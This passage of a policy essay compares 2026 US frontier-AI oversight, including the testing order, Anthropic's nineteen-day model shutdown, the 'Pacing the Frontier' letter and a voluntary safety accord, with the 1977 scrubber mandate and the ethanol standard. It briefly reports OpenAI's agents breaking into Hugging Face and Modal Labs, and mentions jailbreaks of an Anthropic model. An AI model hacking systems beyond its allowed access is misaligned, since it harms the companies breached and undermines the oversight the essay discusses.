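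Aschenbrenner replies that power will be concentrated anyway, and that courts, elections and an army sworn to the constitution are better safeguards than a company's board. He would have the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. But under the chain of command he admires, an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement. Gibbons notes that members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to order a first strike, and sees a similar danger in letting the head of one AI company decide what to release. Giving that decision to the president would still leave it with one person.

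Several governments could share the decision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership between allied democracies and companies. According to the paper, this partnership would be less secure than a purely national project, but would probably be more legitimate and harder to misuse because more people would have to agree. China would still be outside the partnership and would have the same reasons for alarm.

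Some people support a merger now because they think one is inevitable and would rather it happened early and carefully. Forethought disagrees that it is inevitable, arguing that two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, and that the government could get what it needs through defence contracts. Aschenbrenner's project might also work through such contracts, so part of this disagreement is about how closely a government can direct several companies before they become one project in practice.

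### The Genesis Mission and the position in December 2026

The United States has not announced the programme that the commission asked for in 2024. The closest in name is the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched under the Department of Energy in November 2025. Gibbons recounts that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" nine months earlier.

The mission's stated goal is more modest. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as an effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose nearly 300 projects in energy, basic science and national security (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). In October it added $159 million for twelve larger awards, averaging about $13 million each.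 One team will simulate a fusion device, another will expand a database of RNA structures, and a third will look for better ways to use underground heat.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses President Trump's term "Super Intelligence", but the awards pay scientists to use AI on specific problems. None of the teams was asked to build a system that outperforms people at everything, and the budget is far too small for that. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, reports contributions from several agencies, but $5 billion is 0.5% of the cost of the trillion-dollar cluster that Aschenbrenner expected.

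Private laboratories supply the mission and remain independent of it. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors. They can keep training their own models, and pausing Genesis would not slow them down. The public dispute about the mission is over money. Its director, Darío Gil, has denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it.

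Genesis is not an AGI project, although it could make one easier to start. According to the Department of Energy's web page *Artificial Intelligence*, it combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI into a single system. The department already has secure sites, staff with security clearances and working relationships with the leading companies. To turn this into Aschenbrenner's project, a president would need much more money, and control over the companies' largest training runs. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, might allow the government to take up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the law permits this without Congress is disputed.

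The safety versions have made less progress. No government has adopted MAGIC or *A Narrow Path*, and none of the 2026 proposals for an international project has been carried out. Turning Genesis into MAGIC would require a treaty as well as funding, and the department would have to agree to let foreign governments help decide what it could build.

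## How the US government used the shared measures in 2026

The US government exerted control over frontier models in 2026 without running an AGI project of its own. It arranged to see companies' models before release, made Anthropic withdraw two of them, and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. If the thesis is right, the disputes that followed should have been about ends. Some were, but others were about money or procedure (who decides, by what rules, and with what right of appeal), and agreeing on a purpose would not have settled those.

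### Executive Order 14409

Official testing was already growing that spring. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre assess early versions of their models before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Trump was due to sign a broader order the same month but postponed the ceremony because he was concerned that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed Executive Order 14409.

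The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark of what it can do in cybersecurity.
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
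3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a compulsory licence. The disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Just Security, a legal website, argued that Trump could not lawfully have created a compulsory licence anyway without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. If so, the disclaimer gave up little presidential power.

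The order's stated aims are to protect American computer systems, stop adversaries from stealing American technology, and develop more advanced AI. The benchmark reflects these aims and covers only cyberattack, one of the four dangers Amodei wanted testers to look for. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or design its own successor, might never count as a covered model. The halt and pacing camps had asked for official testing, but this test covers little of what worries them.

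Before the signing, the dispute was over how many days the government should get. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, compares the signed text with the draft Trump rejected in May. The draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that Politico called the final 30 days the industry's "latest victory". A commentator in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* considered the order a major win for the administration's safety faction and a loss for Sacks's wing. These verdicts are compatible because Politico was comparing the order with a stricter draft, while the commentator was comparing it with what Trump's remarks had led people to expect.

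Commercial interest explains much of this haggling, since developers earn nothing from a model until they release it. BGR noticed a second change that may matter more in the long run. The signed order gives the Secretary of Commerce, whose department promotes American industry, a formal role in a process that security officials otherwise run.

### The export-control order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

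SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. An AI company does not normally know its users' nationality, and Anthropic decided that it could not check reliably in real time. The only sure way to comply was to turn both models off for everyone, including Americans. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company did so late that Friday.

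The government did not publish the order, so accounts of its reasons come from Anthropic and press reports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* relays the company's account that officials were worried about reported jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), from the risk-analysis firm RANE, adds that Amazon had reportedly given the administration a report on one such jailbreak of Mythos 5, and that the White House then worried about China's access to the model. Anthropic called the matter a "misunderstanding".

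On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and said it would begin restoring access the next day. Customers had been without the two models for nineteen days. The programmer Simon Willison preserved the announcement on his blog (Willison (2026)).

In this case, export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, cut American customers off from an American company's product. They kept some of Anthropic's researchers from using its best models but did not stop the company from training its next one. Someone who wants to halt AI development would therefore have gained almost nothing from the episode, even though it was the most forceful action the US government had taken against an AI company.

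Racers also had reason to be unhappy. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releasing and exporting frontier models could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. This extends the old argument about chip exports to finished models. That part of the conflict was about purpose, and it divided the race camp.

Anthropic objected to the procedure behind the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It wanted the government to use this power through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

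Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes a less charitable explanation, that officials were not very frightened by the model and were mainly punishing Anthropic, a company they disliked. Anthropic had already clashed with the government by trying to insist on safeguards for military use of Claude, and in March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026).

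The administration's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later makes a pure vendetta against Anthropic less likely. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. It added that this should not become "the long-term default". Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from this that Anthropic had not been singled out. The argument is good but incomplete, because officials made a request to OpenAI before its launch but gave Anthropic a formal order after its launch. The feud could still have contributed to that difference.

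The June executive order gave agencies 60 days to build the benchmark and set a threshold, but the government banned Fable 5 on day ten. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks, so they had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts they needed. He called the resulting system "almost vibes-based", in remarks that PYMNTS reprinted. Someone who wants to agree on measures now and argue about purposes later can cite this as a strong example, because staff who already knew how to test a jailbreak might have told the White House within days how serious it was. Someone who wants to settle the purpose first can point out that the government neither waited for the test nor needed it to impose the ban.

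### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, during which they had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs. Altman, until then a leading accelerationist, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

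A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" with 1,134 signatures (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day, and Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The signatories could all support the letter because it requires little action soon. It calls for Washington to back international work on technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but not for anyone to slow down. In its endorsement, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI expects the need to arise "at some point in the future" but does not say when. The letter sets no conditions for using the tools, which postpones the decision about when to use them.

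OpenAI hoped the American government would lead the work, but the government was building its tools for examining frontier models for a different purpose. A classified benchmark of hacking ability helps the NSA decide which models to examine first. It cannot show China that an American company has slowed down, because Chinese officials would have to see the test, which is secret. Pacing would also require regular measurements of how much research AI is doing inside the companies, which the June order does not mention. Employees who hoped to extend the existing review would have needed new tests and officials willing to share some of the results abroad.

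Money helps explain why the employees appealed to the government. Axios compares the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would rather that everybody slowed down but loses most if it slows down alone. The Next Web observes that the letter came days after the same companies had championed open models. Willison notes that Anthropic had stayed out of that earlier campaign while insisting that it had never called for a ban on open weights. A company can consistently support both letters if the most capable models stay closed, because anyone with enough chips can keep improving a published model, regardless of any agreement among the laboratories to slow down.

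### A framework nobody could read

The executive order's 60 days ran out on 1 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House and agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The administration did not publish it. Smaller laboratories were unhappy. A startup that cannot read the rules does not know whether its next model will need a review, while several of its largest competitors attended the meeting.

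Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article of 13 October, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He lists basic questions still unanswered ten weeks after the meeting, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to see it, and whether a participating company may still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters to anyone who wants international limits on AI, because another country is unlikely to accept limits based on tests it is not allowed to repeat.

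A voluntary scheme can work as a licence without any change in the law. A developer is allowed to release its model without asking the government, but asking first is much safer, because the Commerce Department has already shut down a competitor's product in one evening. A statutory licence would normally come with published criteria and some way to challenge a refusal, but the June order creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government.

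People with very different politics object to this. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted in early June that the order would become an involuntary approval regime, and counted the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 episodes as proof. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework, as Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. A week later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praised the administration's efforts and asked it to publish the text. These critics agree in the way Sunstein describes, since they all want clear public rules but would disagree about what the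 rules should be.

Because the text is secret, this dispute about procedure is hard to separate from the question of purpose. A published threshold would show whether officials mainly wanted to keep models from China, to protect banks and hospitals from hackers, or to stop models that their makers could not control. Until outsiders can read it, each camp can imagine that the review serves its own end, or fear that it serves someone else's. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* had already described this way of governing in June as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

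### The White House Accord and the blocked bill

By September there seemed to be more agreement on purpose than ever before. Amodei and Altman both said that AI development needed to slow down, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) thought would be harder to put into practice. Two weeks later, on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence set out what their companies and four others would actually promise. Mascellino describes four layers of control:

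1. The company monitors a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that the model does not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

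None of the layers concerns speed. The Accord provides no penalty for breaking it and gives nobody the power to stop a release. If an outside evaluator found that a model could escape its test environment, the board committee would have to make sure the fault was fixed, but the Accord leaves open whether the fix must come before the launch.

Basu recounts that the same day, during Altman's speech at an OpenAI event, the New York Times reported that senior people at the company had dismissed safety warnings from their own colleagues months before its models hacked anyone. On that account, better monitoring would not have helped much, because OpenAI's staff had already noticed the danger and the people in charge had not acted. The Accord's remedy is the board committee, which can insist on repairs but belongs to the same company.

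Amodei called the Accord a start, while Sacks treated it as the end point. Others present used it for their own purposes. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' self-policing. Huang emphasised trust, saying "Safety is how trust is earned." He sells chips, so he needs customers to trust AI, whatever they think about superintelligence.

There were also electoral reasons to hold a signing ceremony. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month had found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm and 55% favored slowing AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports these figures, along with Trump's renewed support for building data centres, which many communities oppose. It also reports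 that OpenAI's Brockman and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. This does not prove that the signatories were insincere, but they had reasons to sign that did not depend on any view about the dangers of AI.

Trump added that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not name possible members. If he creates the board, the choice of members could matter more than anything in the Accord, because they would have to decide all the questions it leaves open.

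On the day of the signing, opponents blocked a bill that would have made review mandatory. Support for binding rules had been growing in Congress. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within days. Six rival companies and a president accepted outside evaluation whose results nobody had to obey, but their agreement did not extend to mandatory review.

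Of the disputes of 2026, the one over compulsory review comes closest to a conflict over ends. Voluntary testing is enough for someone who mainly wants to reassure customers and voters. Stopping dangerous releases takes a law, because the developer that most needs stopping is the least likely to volunteer. The bill's opponents may have had other reasons too, such as cost or distrust of whichever agency would do the reviewing. Even so, compulsory review raises the question of what happens when a model fails, which the Accord avoids.

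### Testing advanced anyway

The year can be read more hopefully. In January 2026 the government had no benchmark for deciding whether a frontier model needed review. Three companies promised the Commerce Department early access in May, and by August the government had ordered a benchmark and agreed on a framework for using it. In September six companies accepted outside evaluators, including Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had both warned that a few gatekeepers might end up controlling AI. Throughout this period, the same people were arguing about licences, China and regulatory capture.

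NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order laid the groundwork for a mandatory system while explicitly rejecting one. It describes a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold as a stronger foundation than Biden's 2023 order provided. The commentator who counted the order as a win for the safety faction agreed that it laid this groundwork, but thought that was a mistake because he expected a licensing regime to follow. People who want to keep the option of mandatory rules open are usually looking at the same measures as people who fear a drift toward such rules.

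Embedded evaluators, previously only a proposal, also began working inside AI companies, though only by invitation. Anthropic admitted METR's staff for their assessment, and OpenAI admitted the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR refused payment, which partly answers Karpf's worry about who pays. But Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see, and nothing suggests that either group could have delayed a model. So far, the companies can also decline to repeat these visits, whereas the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison can return without the bank's consent.

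The hopeful reading is therefore right about measures for gathering information, which advanced because every camp could use the information without giving anything up. The government's power to stop a release also grew, but through secret rules and a law written for exports, which give supporters of a public process little to build on.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 3 November elections and take control in January 2027, which may change who gets to use these tools. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Congress might obtain the framework by subpoena. The administration was still refusing to discuss it in early November, according to The Information. Congress can also consider Amodei's legislative outline, which includes a legal duty to admit embedded evaluators.

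Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, said that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. A Democratic committee might want to extend the NSA's benchmark to biological weapons and automated research, and to make a failed test block a release. Trump could veto a bill with these provisions, and the Commerce Department would still have its export controls.

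## The 1977 scrubber mandate: environmentalists and high-sulfur coal

The AI disputes of 2026 are too recent to show what happens to a shared measure over a decade or more, but an older alliance over air pollution has a longer record. In 1977 environmental groups and producers of high-sulfur coal both supported a law that in practice made new American power plants install scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from smoke. The environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while the producers wanted power companies to keep buying their coal, the dirtiest on the market. The alliance closely matches Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists".

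### The 1971 standard

Congress first authorized federal emission limits for new power plants in 1970. In December 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited large new plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in their fuel. A typical 500-megawatt plant burns about 5,000 million Btu an hour, according to *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit appeals court decision that later reviewed the dispute. Such a plant could therefore emit about three tons of sulfur dioxide an hour.

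A power company could meet the limit by building a scrubber or by buying coal with so little sulfur that it didn't need one. A scrubber sprays a mixture of water and ground limestone into the exhaust gases, where it reacts with the sulfur dioxide to form a sludge. Stanton reports in *Regional Conflict and the Clean Air Act* that most companies chose low-sulfur coal because the early scrubbers were unreliable and usually cost more, even when the coal had to be transported from the West.

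*The Clean Air Act, the Electric Utilities, and the Coal Market* (Thomasian 1982), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, estimated that a 500-megawatt plant without emission controls would emit about 92,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year from high-sulfur coal and 7,700 tons from low-sulfur coal. Western coal is generally low in sulfur, midwestern coal is moderate to high, and Appalachia has both kinds. During the 1970s, high-sulfur producers lost market share.

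### Why both sides wanted scrubbers

In 1976 the Sierra Club and two chapters of the Navajo Tribe asked the EPA to make new plants remove 90% of their sulfur dioxide. Navajo residents had been complaining since 1973 about fumes over their homes in the Southwest, where plants could meet the 1971 limit without a scrubber by burning local low-sulfur coal. A required percentage would make those plants clean their smoke too. Environmental groups had also won a court ruling that the EPA must prevent significant deterioration where the air was still clean. They believed strict rules would push industry to develop better technology.

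High-sulfur producers wanted scrubbers because a company that had to build one anyway would have little reason to pay extra for cleaner coal. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, wrote at the time that miners' unions had a stake too, since eastern mines were largely unionized and western ones were not. It also suggested that environmentalists would welcome any new obstacle to western coal development.

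To see how the percentage worked, suppose a midwestern plant can buy local coal for $1.00 per million Btu or western coal for $1.20 delivered (these prices are invented). Untreated, the local coal would emit 6 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu and the western coal 1.2. A full scrubber adds $0.40 per million Btu, and a lighter one that removes 70% of the sulfur dioxide adds $0.25.

| Rule | Cost with western coal | Cost with local coal | Cheaper choice |
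|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 limit of 1.2 pounds | $1.20, no scrubber | $1.40 | Western |
| 90% removal for all coal | $1.60 | $1.40 | Local |
| 70% for the cleanest coal, 90% for the dirtiest | $1.45 | $1.40 | Local, narrowly |

If the plant switches to local coal and removes 90% of the sulfur dioxide, it emits 0.6 pounds instead of 1.2. The environmentalists get a cleaner plant, the producers keep their customer, and people who buy electricity pay for both. But the same scrubber with western coal would have cut emissions to 0.12 pounds, a fifth as much.

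In August 1977, Congress amended the law to require new plants to achieve "a percentage reduction" in emissions compared with burning untreated fuel. The committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills added this wording after both chambers had voted on those bills. According to its report, the aim was to stop plants from complying just by burning untreated low-sulfur coal. The law did not specify a percentage or mention scrubbers, but the EPA could choose a percentage that only scrubbers could achieve.

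The best-known account of the alliance is by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, who published it as an article in 1980 and as a book, *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*, in 1981. According to them, the high-sulfur producers stopped campaigning against strict pollution rules and broke with the power companies, their usual allies, once they saw that compulsory scrubbing would benefit them. Environmental lawyers in turn took up the producers' argument. One who represented the Sierra Club complained that the 1971 standard made eastern high-sulfur coal hard to sell.

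The alliance was therefore deliberate in that each side knew what the other wanted and found it useful. It was probably not a negotiated pact, since environmentalists had asked for scrubbers before the producers became interested. Congress also did not hide the producers' aim. The parties in the later court case agreed that the law had six purposes, including reducing emissions as much as practicable and making new plants burn high-sulfur fuel, which would leave the cleaner fuel for old plants that were harder to control.

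A separate vote in June 1977 shows how little the two groups shared beyond the scrubber. Senator Howard Metzenbaum of Ohio, a high-sulfur state, proposed an amendment letting a governor, the EPA or the president require power plants to use local or regional coal. It would protect miners without promising cleaner air, and the Senate passed it 45 to 44. Stanton found that senators from high-sulfur states tended to support the amendment and those from low-sulfur states tended to oppose it. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to vote for it, but a senator's record on environmental votes made no statistically significant difference.

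### The rulemaking of 1978 and 1979

The EPA still had to choose the numbers. In September 1978 it proposed "full scrubbing", which would require nearly all new plants to remove 85% of their sulfur dioxide whatever coal they burned. The Department of Energy and a group of power companies suggested alternatives that gave plants credit for burning cleaner coal. One "partial scrubbing" option that the EPA studied set the minimum removal at 33%.

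Environmentalists and high-sulfur producers could both support requiring plants to remove a high percentage of the sulfur, but they disagreed about the ceiling on what a plant could emit after scrubbing. At 90% removal, a ceiling of 1.2 pounds allows coal that would emit up to 12 pounds untreated (1.2 ÷ 0.1), which includes nearly all American coal. A ceiling of 0.55 pounds lowers that limit to 5.5 pounds. Producers could wash some of the sulfur out of the coal first, but a low enough ceiling would still make some of their reserves unusable.

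By early 1979 EPA staff were considering ceilings as low as 0.55 pounds. The National Coal Association, the industry's trade group, objected. At a meeting in April, the EPA presented estimates that 5 to 10% of coal reserves in northern Appalachia and 12 to 25% of those in the eastern Midwest would need more than 90% scrubbing to meet a ceiling of 0.55, even after the coal was washed. The association's figures were similar. Later that month, officials from the association met the head of the EPA and a senior White House aide in the office of Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the Senate majority leader. President Carter also discussed the rule with the EPA.

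The EPA kept the ceiling at 1.2 pounds. It acknowledged that plants could technically meet a stricter one, but it expected power companies to avoid coal that left them no margin for error. It said a lower ceiling would conflict with the law's purpose of encouraging the use of high-sulfur coal. The agency could side with Byrd and the coal association without ignoring the law, because Congress had already included their aim in it. The conflict that Congress had postponed in 1977 had returned in less than two years as a dispute over the ceiling. A law that required safety tests for AI models but left an agency to choose the passing score would allow the same kind of conflict to return when the agency set the score.

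The final rule of June 1979 compromised on the percentage. A plant had to remove 90% of its sulfur dioxide, or as little as 70% if its emissions fell below 0.6 pounds. Coal that would emit 2 pounds untreated therefore needed 70% removal (2 × 0.3 = 0.6), coal at 4 pounds needed 85%, and coal at 6 pounds or more needed 90%. The EPA hoped the lower requirement for low-sulfur coal would encourage dry scrubbing, a newer process that used less water and energy.

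The EPA's computer model compared the main options for 1995. These are its results on the assumption that companies would use dry scrubbers where they made sense:

| Projection for 1995 | 1971 standard | Partial scrubbing (33% minimum) | Final rule (70–90%) | Full scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur dioxide from US power plants (million tons) | 23.8 | 20.9 | 20.5 | 20.7 |
| Of which in the West | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
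| Added annual cost (billions of 1978 dollars) | – | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Midwestern coal production (million tons) | 391 | 452 | 450 | 488 |
| Appalachian coal production (million tons) | 524 | 486 | 484 | 465 |
| Western coal shipped east (million tons) | 99 | 59 | 70 | 55 |

The Midwest gained the most from scrubbing. Appalachia was expected to produce less coal than under the 1971 standard, probably because its own low-sulfur mines would lose their advantage too. Eastern coal producers therefore did not all have the same interests. Full scrubbing, which the Sierra Club wanted, would have made western air cleaner but would not have reduced national emissions below their level under the final rule.

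### Sierra Club v. Costle

The Sierra Club and California's air pollution agency sued, arguing that the law required the same high percentage removal for all coal. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) challenged the 1.2-pound ceiling, alleging that the EPA had been ready to lower it until the coal industry and its political allies lobbied the agency after the deadline for public comments. Power companies also sued, arguing that 90% removal was too strict. The coal association joined the case to defend the ceiling against EDF, so groups that had both supported scrubbers now opposed each other in court.

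In April 1981 the D.C. Circuit upheld the whole rule. The court held that the EPA could vary the percentage with the sulfur content of the coal, and that officials could meet interested parties after the comment period. It found no persuasive evidence that Byrd had pressed the agency to consider anything the law made irrelevant. The judges acknowledged that a president might privately steer an agency towards one of several defensible decisions, and that courts could not police this. Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Upholds NSPS for Coal-Fired Plants* (1981) reports that people closely involved in the rulemaking said the EPA's published reasons were the real ones, though they were unlikely to say otherwise.

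No party asked the court to let new plants comply by burning untreated low-sulfur coal. The alliance had broken up over the ceiling, but the measure it had agreed on was no longer in dispute.

### Whether scrubbers were worth it

In the subtitle of their book, Ackerman and Hassler call the law a "Multibillion-Dollar Bail-Out for High-Sulfur Coal Producers". They argued that scrubbing would cost the public tens of billions of dollars to meet goals that could be reached faster and more cheaply. One alternative was to wash coal before burning it, which removes 20 to 40% of the sulfur. As Brady (1982) explains in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air, Bruce A. Ackerman and William T. Hassler*, they thought Congress had made a general mistake by prescribing the means of cleaning the air, when it should have set goals for air quality and held the agency to them. That approach requires agreement on ends rather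 than means, which is harder to reach when the people who have to agree want different things.

They also argued that strict rules for new plants would keep old ones running. A power company could replace an ageing plant with one that needed an expensive scrubber, or keep running the old plant under a state limit. Some states allowed existing plants to emit as much as 16 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu, about thirteen times the limit for a new plant.

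Lowell Smith, an EPA official, and Russell Randle, a former colleague, replied in a private capacity in 1981 with *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*. They accepted that the critique was useful on how Congress and the EPA made decisions, but said it attacked a "straw man" because most of its figures concerned the full-scrubbing proposal of 1978, not the final rule. They calculated that the proposal would have raised emissions in the Midwest by 171,000 tons a year compared with the 1971 standard, while the final rule would lower them by 186,000. They also found that washing coal cost between $200 and $2,800 per ton of sulfur dioxide removed, depending on the coal, so it was often no cheaper than scrubbing. And they argued that a company relying on clean coal could save money by secretly burning dirtier coal, while a company with a scrubber had less to gain by cheating because it had already paid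 most of the cost of scrubbing.

The reply is convincing about the proposal, although the improvement in the Midwest depended on dry scrubbing being as cheap as the EPA expected. The first full-scale dry scrubbers were not yet running. The reply is less convincing about cost. The following year, Thomasian estimated that the final rule would cost $2,411 per ton of sulfur dioxide removed beyond the 1971 standard. If new plants could instead pay old ones to cut emissions, the country could get the same total reduction for $550 a ton.

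The EPA had warned that stricter rules might delay the retirement of old plants. In its model, the final rule raised emissions from plants already covered by earlier rules by about 0.3 million tons, a small effect next to the 3.9 million tons it cut from new plants. Later events suggest that old plants mattered more than the model implied. According to NYU Law's *A Law's Tragic Flaw*, Revesz and Lienke write that companies kept old plants running for decades longer than legislators had expected, and that their emissions caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. They mainly blame the 1970 decision to exempt existing plants from national standards. Oren (2016), in *Struggling for Context*, replies that the exemption looks like a mistake only in retrospect. The scrubber rule widened an existing gap between old and new plants, and state rules that made companies wait years for a return on a new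 plant gave them another reason to keep the old ones.

### Tradable allowances and the miners

In 1990 Congress turned to the old plants. NRRI (1992), a research institute for state utility regulators, describes a programme to cut yearly sulfur dioxide emissions to 10 million tons below their 1980 level by 2000, and then to cap those from power producers at 8.95 million tons. Each producer needed an allowance for every ton it emitted and could buy or sell allowances. It could install scrubbers, switch to cleaner coal, or pay another company to make the cut, whichever was cheapest. The programme resembled the trading that Thomasian had studied, and it served the environmentalists' end without mandating scrubbers, which they and the coal producers had once both supported.

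High-sulfur coal still got a concession. According to EPA (2017), the dirtiest plants had to reduce their emissions by January 1995, but those that committed to buying scrubbers could take two more years and keep burning high-sulfur coal. The Energy Information Administration's *Electric Utility Phase I Acid Rain Compliance Strategies* reports that only about 10% of the affected generating units were going to install scrubbers, though these would account for a large share of the reduction. Many more were switching fuels or acquiring allowances.

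The environmentalists ultimately got more of what they wanted than the high-sulfur producers did. The 1979 rule gave them scrubbers on new plants and cleaner air in the West, but not the lower ceiling, and it did not cover old plants, which Congress addressed later. The producers won the argument about the ceiling but gained less from it than they had hoped. In 1982 Thomasian projected that, compared with the 1971 standard, the rule would keep only about 24 million tons of western coal a year out of eastern and midwestern markets by 2000, when national production would be 1.9 billion tons. The West would produce two-thirds of the country's coal with or without scrubbers, because western coal was cheaper to mine and western states were building their own power plants.

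When companies switched to low-sulfur coal in the 1990s, many of the sales that high-sulfur miners lost went to other miners in the East rather than the West. The EIA expected the companies to buy two-thirds of their low-sulfur coal from central Appalachia, including southern West Virginia.

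## The US ethanol mandate: farm income, energy security and climate

Environmentalists got much of what they wanted from the scrubber rule but less from the ethanol mandate, which they supported alongside corn growers and people who wanted the United States to import less oil. The mandate, called the Renewable Fuel Standard, requires companies that refine or import motor fuel to include a minimum volume of fuel made from plants or waste. Congress created it in 2005 and greatly expanded it in 2007.

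### The volumes and the emissions rules

The 2005 law required 4 billion gallons in 2006, rising to 7.5 billion in 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026), the 2007 law raised the target to 36 billion gallons by 2022 and divided it among types of fuel. From 2015, ethanol from corn starch could count for at most 15 billion gallons a year. The rest had to be "advanced" fuel, such as biodiesel, and by 2022 most of that had to be cellulosic fuel, made from grasses, wood and crop waste.

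Each type of fuel also had to emit less greenhouse gas than gasoline or diesel, counting everything from growing the crop to burning the fuel. The required saving was 20% for corn ethanol, 50% for advanced fuel and 60% for cellulosic fuel, but the 20% rule applied only to plants whose construction began after 19 December 2007. Americans used more than 9 billion gallons of ethanol in 2008, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) study *The Impact of Ethanol Use on Food Prices and Greenhouse-Gas Emissions* (Gecan, Johansson and FitzGerald, 2009). Few of the newer plants could have been running that year, so more than half of the 15 billion gallons could come from plants with no emissions target.

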